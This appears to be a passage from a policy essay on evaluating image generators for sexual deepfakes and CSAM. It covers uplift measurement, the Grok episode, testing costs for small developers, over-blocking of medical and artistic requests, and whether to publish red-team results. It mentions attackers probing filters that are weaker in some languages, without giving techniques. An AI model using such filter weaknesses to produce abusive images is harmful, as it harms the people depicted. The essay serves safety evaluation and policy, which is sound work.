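Suppose participants try to put a consenting volunteer into a different, harmless scene. If they make two convincing pictures an hour with an ordinary photo editor and 100 with the generator, U is 50. If nobody succeeds without AI, U is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the system gives people a new ability. But a small study can produce an infinite U by chance. If ten people all fail without AI, as many as a quarter of similar people might still be able to do the task.

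Measuring uplift is attractive because it directs effort to where it will do some good. Delaying a generator achieves little if everyone who would misuse it already has something just as good. But U depends on which tools the comparison group may use. If they may use existing face-swap apps and make 80 pictures an hour, U falls from 50 to 1.25. The new generator then looks almost harmless, and each bad product would make the next one easier to justify.

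The Grok episode is a good reason not to rely on this comparison for intimate images. Apps that undress people in photographs existed long before December 2025, so a skilled and determined user may have gained little. But a one-click feature on a large social network led to millions of sexualised pictures, because it reached people who would never have looked for such an app. An experiment with motivated participants would largely miss that effect.

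Uplift is also difficult to measure for CSAM, since neither group may lawfully attempt the task. Researchers would need a proxy, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, for example, that it should explain more than 25% of the variation in performance on similar tasks. That could leave nearly three quarters unexplained, which is a weak basis for approving a release. Uplift seems most useful as a second measure for open-weight models and adaptors, where a regulator wants to know whether a new file makes prohibited images easier to produce. A low uplift result should not excuse a company whose own service produces such images on request.

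### Costs for small and open-source developers

A bill of $128,000 is trivial for a company that makes billions of pictures a week, but it could end a project run by volunteers. Thorn accepts that some measures are out of reach for smaller organisations, and it lists third-party audits as a future opportunity. If only large companies can afford to comply, the standard will also protect them from competition.

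However, small products are not necessarily safe, as Daffalla and colleagues showed in their audit of face-swap apps. The audit needed only four swaps per app, which anyone can run in a few minutes, so a basic test need not cost much. The standard could require this basic test of everyone and reserve the full test for products with many users or models that developers intend to publish. Public laboratories could test open models for free, and small companies could share photographs of volunteers and calibrated judges. A small developer that builds on somebody else's model could reuse the tests of that model and pay only to test its changes.

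Kale and colleagues discuss the view that technical safeguards create a false sense that the problem is solvable, at the expense of education, support for victims and law enforcement. They reply that policy and technical work have to go together. This seems right, but since testing competes with that other work for money, it is also a reason to keep tests cheap where the danger is small.

### Pictures that people are entitled to make

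Strict safeguards will also block legitimate requests from doctors, artists, underwear shops and parents. Thorn warns that removing too much from the training data can reduce a model's other abilities. Kale and colleagues cite children's medical images as a case where harmful and legitimate concepts are hard to separate. They consider measuring and reducing these side effects critical if developers are to adopt safeguards.

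An overall limit on blocked requests is not enough to protect these users. In the worked example, the service blocked 45 of 3,000 harmless requests, which is within its 2% limit. If 100 of the 3,000 were medical and 20 of those were blocked, the service would meet the limit while blocking one medical request in five. The standard should therefore require separate figures for the main legitimate uses, as it does for languages and skin tones.

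Defenders of strict filters can reply that wrongly allowing an image is worse than wrongly refusing one. An artist whose request is refused can usually use another tool, but a person whose intimate image spreads online can't undo it. This argument is persuasive for a general consumer app. It is less so for medicine, where a separate service for verified professionals, with its own tests and safety case, would probably be better than a looser filter for everyone.

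### How much to publish

Publishing test results could help attackers. They could use a table of results by language to find where a filter is weakest, and a list of successful prompts would save them from searching for their own. But if companies publish nothing, outsiders can't check their claims, and a careless company can describe its tests in the same reassuring language as a careful one.

A company can safely publish most of what outsiders need, including the claim, the attacker's budget, the number of testers and attempts, the judge's recall, the number of failures and the share of harmless requests it blocked. It can give the successful prompts and the details of unfixed weaknesses only to a regulator or auditor. Thorn already shares its set of dangerous prompts only on request, and Vaccaro and colleagues propose repositories with controlled access for sensitive methods.

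The filter that is weak in one language is a harder case, because users of that language have an interest in knowing about it. The company could fix the filter before publishing the figure, or stop offering the feature in that language until the filter is fixed. If it does neither within a fixed period, the regulator should publish the figure, since attackers will probably find the weakness anyway.
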